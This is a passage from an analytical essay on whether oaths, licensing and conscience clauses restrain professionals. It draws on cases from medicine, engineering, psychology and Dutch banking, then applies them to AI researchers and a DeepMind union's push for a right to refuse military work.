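State law required a doctor to be present at executions, so the board allowed doctors to attend but not to help. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the banned tasks included monitoring vital signs, choosing injection sites, preparing the drugs and giving technical advice. Nearly anyone who knew what a doctor had done could have used this list to judge whether the doctor had broken the board's rule. Less than three weeks later, the state approved a new procedure that a doctor could not follow without disobeying the board. It required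 a doctor to monitor the prisoner's "essential body functions" and tell the warden about any signs of undue pain.

On 6 March the prison department sued the board. It also told a court that it could not carry out Allen Holman's execution, due three days later, because no doctor would risk being disciplined, and the court cancelled the execution. The department had a reason to stress this obstacle, since it was asking a judge to remove it, but the case is still unusually good evidence that the threat of discipline had an effect. Within seven weeks the board had made it impossible to find a doctor, which the medical association had not done in decades of opposing doctors' involvement in executions.

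The board lost in the trial court that September and in the state's supreme court on 1 May 2009, by four votes to three (Orendain, 2009, *NC executions could resume*). The majority held that state law "envisions physician participation in executions in some professional capacity", so the board could not punish doctors for it. The dissent argued that only the legislature could reduce the board's authority (quoted in Death Penalty Information Center, 2025, *North Carolina Supreme Court Overrules State Medical Board's Ban on Doctor Participation*). The board kept its opinion but could no longer enforce it. American Medical News (2009) described the board's policy as the only one in the country that had made it punishable to break the association's rule on executions, and expected the ruling to deter other boards from adopting similar policies.

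North Carolina law now excludes "any assistance whatsoever" with an execution from the practice of medicine. The state has not executed anyone since 2006, but the Clearinghouse attributes that to other causes.

All three premises were true of North Carolina's doctors, but the board still failed because it got its power from the state, and the state wanted the work done. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that whoever gives the professional body its power will let it forbid the work.

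### Engineers without licences

In the United States, a licensed engineer has to approve the plans for a public bridge. Most states don't require a licence for engineers who design products for a manufacturer, because the company is responsible for what it sells. By common estimates, only about a fifth of American engineers are licensed. Someone who designs missiles for an arms company usually doesn't need a licence, so a licensing board that forbade weapons work couldn't enforce the ban on most of the people who do it.

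Legislators have sometimes narrowed these exemptions after a disaster. In September 2018 a gas company's faulty work plan caused explosions and fires across three towns in Massachusetts, killing one person. The state had not required a licensed engineer to approve the plan. By the end of the year it had ended the exemption for such work, on the advice of federal investigators. This was politically easy because there had been a single visible accident with an obvious cause, and weapons that work as intended are unlikely to produce the same reaction.

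### Psychologists and interrogations

American psychologists who treat patients need a state licence, and many also belong to the American Psychological Association (APA). After the attacks of September 2001, psychologists advised interrogators at Guantánamo Bay and in secret CIA prisons. In 2005 an APA task force concluded that psychologists could ethically assist national security interrogations. Most of the task force's voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies.

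The American Psychological Association consistently condemned torture, which made its guidance on interrogations look stricter than it was. In July 2015, a report it had commissioned from the lawyer David Hoffman concluded that some association officials had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the guidance no tighter than the department's own rules. Several people criticised in the report dispute this, and some sued for defamation.

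Licensing boards didn't make up for the weak guidance. In 2011 the Texas board dismissed a complaint against James Mitchell, one of the two psychologists who designed the CIA's interrogation programme. The American Psychological Association couldn't expel him because he had left it in 2006. In 2008, 59% of voting members backed a ban on working in prisons that violated international law, except for psychologists working for the detainees. The association adopted the ban as policy but said its ethics committee couldn't enforce it.

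A month after Hoffman's report, the association's council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations altogether. By the end of the year the military had withdrawn psychologists from much of their work with detainees at Guantánamo, even though no court had ordered it to and the association could not have taken away anyone's licence. But by 2015 the harshest interrogations had been over for years, so complying required the military to give up much less than it would have in 2003.

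### Measuring the effect of a code

Few researchers have tested whether codes and oaths change what people do. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short stories that each posed an ethical problem at work. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest computing society, and compared their answers with a control group's.

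The code made no significant difference. "We were unable to find any effect," Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), the researchers' university. But the study could have missed a modest effect. If the participants split evenly into groups of 84, and half of the control group chose the ethical answer to a given story, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 22 percentage points and would often have missed a difference of 10. Combining the answers to all 11 stories makes the test more sensitive, but how much more depends on how consistently each person answers.

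The participants were also describing what they would do in a hypothetical situation, with no money or job at risk. They had not sworn to follow the code and could not be punished for ignoring it. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that showing people a good set of rules will improve their decisions, but it doesn't test whether promising to follow those rules would.

The researchers did find that participants who knew of a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it. Never Work in Theory's *Ethics in decision making* (2022) warns that the sample for this comparison was very small. People who follow such news may also already care more about ethics, which could explain the difference even if the news had no effect on them.

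### The Dutch bankers' oath

Since 2015, Dutch law has required everyone who works for a bank to swear an oath to act with integrity and put customers' interests first. They also come under a disciplinary body, which can reprimand them, fine them up to €25,000 or bar them from the industry for up to three years. Many of its cases concern ordinary misconduct, such as forging a customer's signature or looking up an acquaintance's account, rather than the large-scale risk-taking that caused the financial crisis of 2008.

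The oath began with little support from the people who had to swear it. Tom Loonen and Mark Rutgers questioned 800 bankers and found that many opposed the oath and knew little about it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016). They doubted that it would promote integrity or restore confidence in the banks.

For *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent professional testers to 201 Dutch financial advisers with a question that set the bank's interests against the customer's. Some testers mentioned the banker's oath before asking for advice, while others used a different ethical reminder, following the design registered in *Moral nudges and financial advice* (Kirchler and Weitzel, 2020). Advisers reminded directly of the oath were less likely to put the bank first. Dutch regulators had expected a stronger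 effect, according to an earlier version of the paper (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2021).

This is better evidence than answers to hypothetical scenarios, because the advisers thought they were dealing with a real customer. But they were all bound by the same oath, so the study measures the effect of being reminded of the oath, not of taking it. An oath that needs a reminder may have little effect on the many days when no customer mentions it.

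The reminder may also have worked by making advisers more afraid of being caught, since a customer who mentions the oath may know where to complain. To separate this fear from conscience, researchers could have testers mention the oath to some advisers and the complaints procedure to others.

### Proposals for AI developers

None of the three premises holds for AI research. Nobody needs permission to train a model or to call themselves an AI researcher. The ACM can expel members who break its code, but employers rarely ask whether an applicant is a member. Conferences can reject papers, which would hurt a doctoral student but would hardly matter to an engineer whose employer keeps the work secret.

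| | Permission to work | Who hears complaints | What a person can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| American doctors | Required | State medical boards | The right to practise |
| American engineers in manufacturing | Usually not required | State boards, if the engineer has a licence | A licence the job may not need |
| Dutch bankers | An oath is required | A disciplinary body for the industry | Up to €25,000, or three years' work in banking |
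| AI researchers | Not required | No body for the whole field | Membership of a society, or a place at a conference |

Several people and organisations have proposed oaths, professional registration or licensing for AI. In 2018 Brad Smith and Harry Shum of Microsoft wrote that a Hippocratic oath for programmers "could make sense", and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni drafted one for AI. BCS, the British chartered institute for computing, argued in 2024 that people in high-stakes AI jobs should be registered professionals who meet independent standards. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models, but such a licence would bind the company, not its staff.

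The 2026 proposals also mostly concern companies. Dario Amodei has proposed outside evaluators who would report on a laboratory's safety practices, and staff at Google DeepMind have asked for an independent body to oversee the company's ethics. Neither the evaluators nor the oversight body could bar an individual from the field.

A licensing law would first have to define who needs a licence. Texas began to license software engineers in 1998, and the ACM opposed this the following year, arguing that nobody yet knew which skills would make software safe. A national exam for software engineers opened in 2013 and closed in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Most software jobs didn't require the licence, so few people had a reason to get one.

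Legislators could avoid defining a profession by licensing only people who work on models trained with very large amounts of computing power. California already uses this measure to decide which models its safety law covers. The licence requirement might apply to several thousand people at a few companies. But a drone can pick out targets with a small model, so the rule would leave out much of the work that signatories of the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons promised to refuse.

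The licensing body might also come to serve the companies it was meant to restrain. In 2006 a North Carolina board made up mostly of practising dentists began ordering non-dentists, who charged less than dentists, to stop offering teeth whitening. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not immune from competition law. An AI board would need members who understand the technology, and many of them would work for the largest laboratories or hope to. They could set requirements that those laboratories already met but a small competitor couldn't afford. Another danger, illustrated by the APA's task force, is that an AI board with several members from the defence industry might decide that weapons work was ethical.

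Requiring a licence to train or publish models would also hurt open research. Students and volunteers publish models that anyone can download and alter, and some of the best-known criticism of AI companies comes from people outside them. The requirement would burden these people most, since a company could pay staff to handle the applications. An exemption for universities and hobbyists would protect them, but a military contractor could then use whatever they published.

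A licensing board also can't easily stop people from moving their work abroad. A surgeon nearly always has to be in the same room as the patient, so the authorities where the patient lives can control who operates. But an AI engineer who loses a licence in California could join a laboratory in another country and still have users in California. This is less of a problem for the largest models, because few places have the necessary computing power and few companies can pay for it.

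Like the research pauses, a licence works only if an authority is willing to enforce it. North Carolina's executions suggest this may be the hardest problem for weapons work, since a government that buys autonomous weapons is unlikely to let a licensing board punish the people who build them.

An oath avoids most of these difficulties because it excludes nobody, but that is also its weakness. The Dutch experiment suggests that an oath could have more effect if a laboratory reminded people of it when they choose a project or a customer, instead of relying on a ceremony they attended years before.

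### A right to refuse work at DeepMind

An employment contract can protect people who decline certain work on grounds of conscience, even when no profession backs them. The employer promises in the contract not to dismiss or demote them for refusing.

Suppose a signatory earns 12 at a company that assigns her to a project her pledge forbids, and the best permitted job elsewhere pays 8. She would lose 4 by refusing and expects to lose only 3 by breaking the pledge, so she does the work. If her contract lets her refuse and stay, and refusing only delays a promotion worth 1 to her, she loses less by keeping the pledge than by breaking it, so she keeps it. A licence works differently, by increasing what someone loses by breaking a promise.

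Staff at Google DeepMind in London have been asking for such a right since the company's Pentagon deal. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) there voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would require Google to negotiate with the union on behalf of staff. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they want Google to restore its ban on AI for weapons, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Only union members voted, not the staff as a whole, as Google pointed out.

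Google refused voluntary union recognition but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that if the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to impose recognition. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported on 1 December that about 1,200 employees would soon vote. Steinhorn's publisher campaigns for workers, and she interviewed two unnamed union supporters, so her account of the company's tactics comes from one side.

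Even if workers vote for union recognition, they might not gain the right to refuse work on moral grounds. Where the committee imposes recognition on an employer, British law entitles the union to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to add more. According to Steinhorn, Google's management is relying on this limit. The unions' formal request had the same scope, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*, and so does Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*. Yet the CWU's public statement, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), still includes "the right of moral refusal" among the workers' demands.

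The union would therefore have to persuade Google to grant the right, and staff have some leverage. One employee told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) that workers would discuss a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini. DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and Steinhorn reports that the company worries about losing them. But in 2024 Google fired 28 employees who had protested against its cloud contract with Israel. They had done more than decline an assignment, but a colleague thinking of refusing work would probably still remember the firings.

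Even a right written into law can cover less than the people relying on it expect. Since 1967, British law has allowed medical staff to refuse to "participate" in abortions on grounds of conscience, except in emergencies. Two Glasgow midwives who supervised other staff on a labour ward argued that this right extended to delegating and overseeing the work. The UK Supreme Court ruled against them in 2014, holding that it protected only people who took part directly. If a court read a conscience clause in a DeepMind contract the same way, an engineer could refuse to tune a model for choosing targets, but perhaps could not refuse to maintain the computers it ran on.

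General-purpose models make this worse, because most people who work on Gemini never receive a military assignment and so have nothing specific to refuse. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, one of the two researchers who drew attention to DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism, resigned because of the company's current military contracts. She told Steinhorn that her daily work no longer motivated her to stay. A right to decline particular projects might not have kept her, because she objected to how the company used its technology and not only to her own tasks.

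A useful clause would therefore have to specify whether an employee can move off a general model once the company sells it to an army. It would also need to have someone other than the employee's manager settle disputes, and to bar pay reviews from counting refusals against people. If Google published the number of refusals each year, without names, outsiders could track refusals that normally leave no public trace. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, though, since it could mean that nobody objected or that nobody dared to use the clause.
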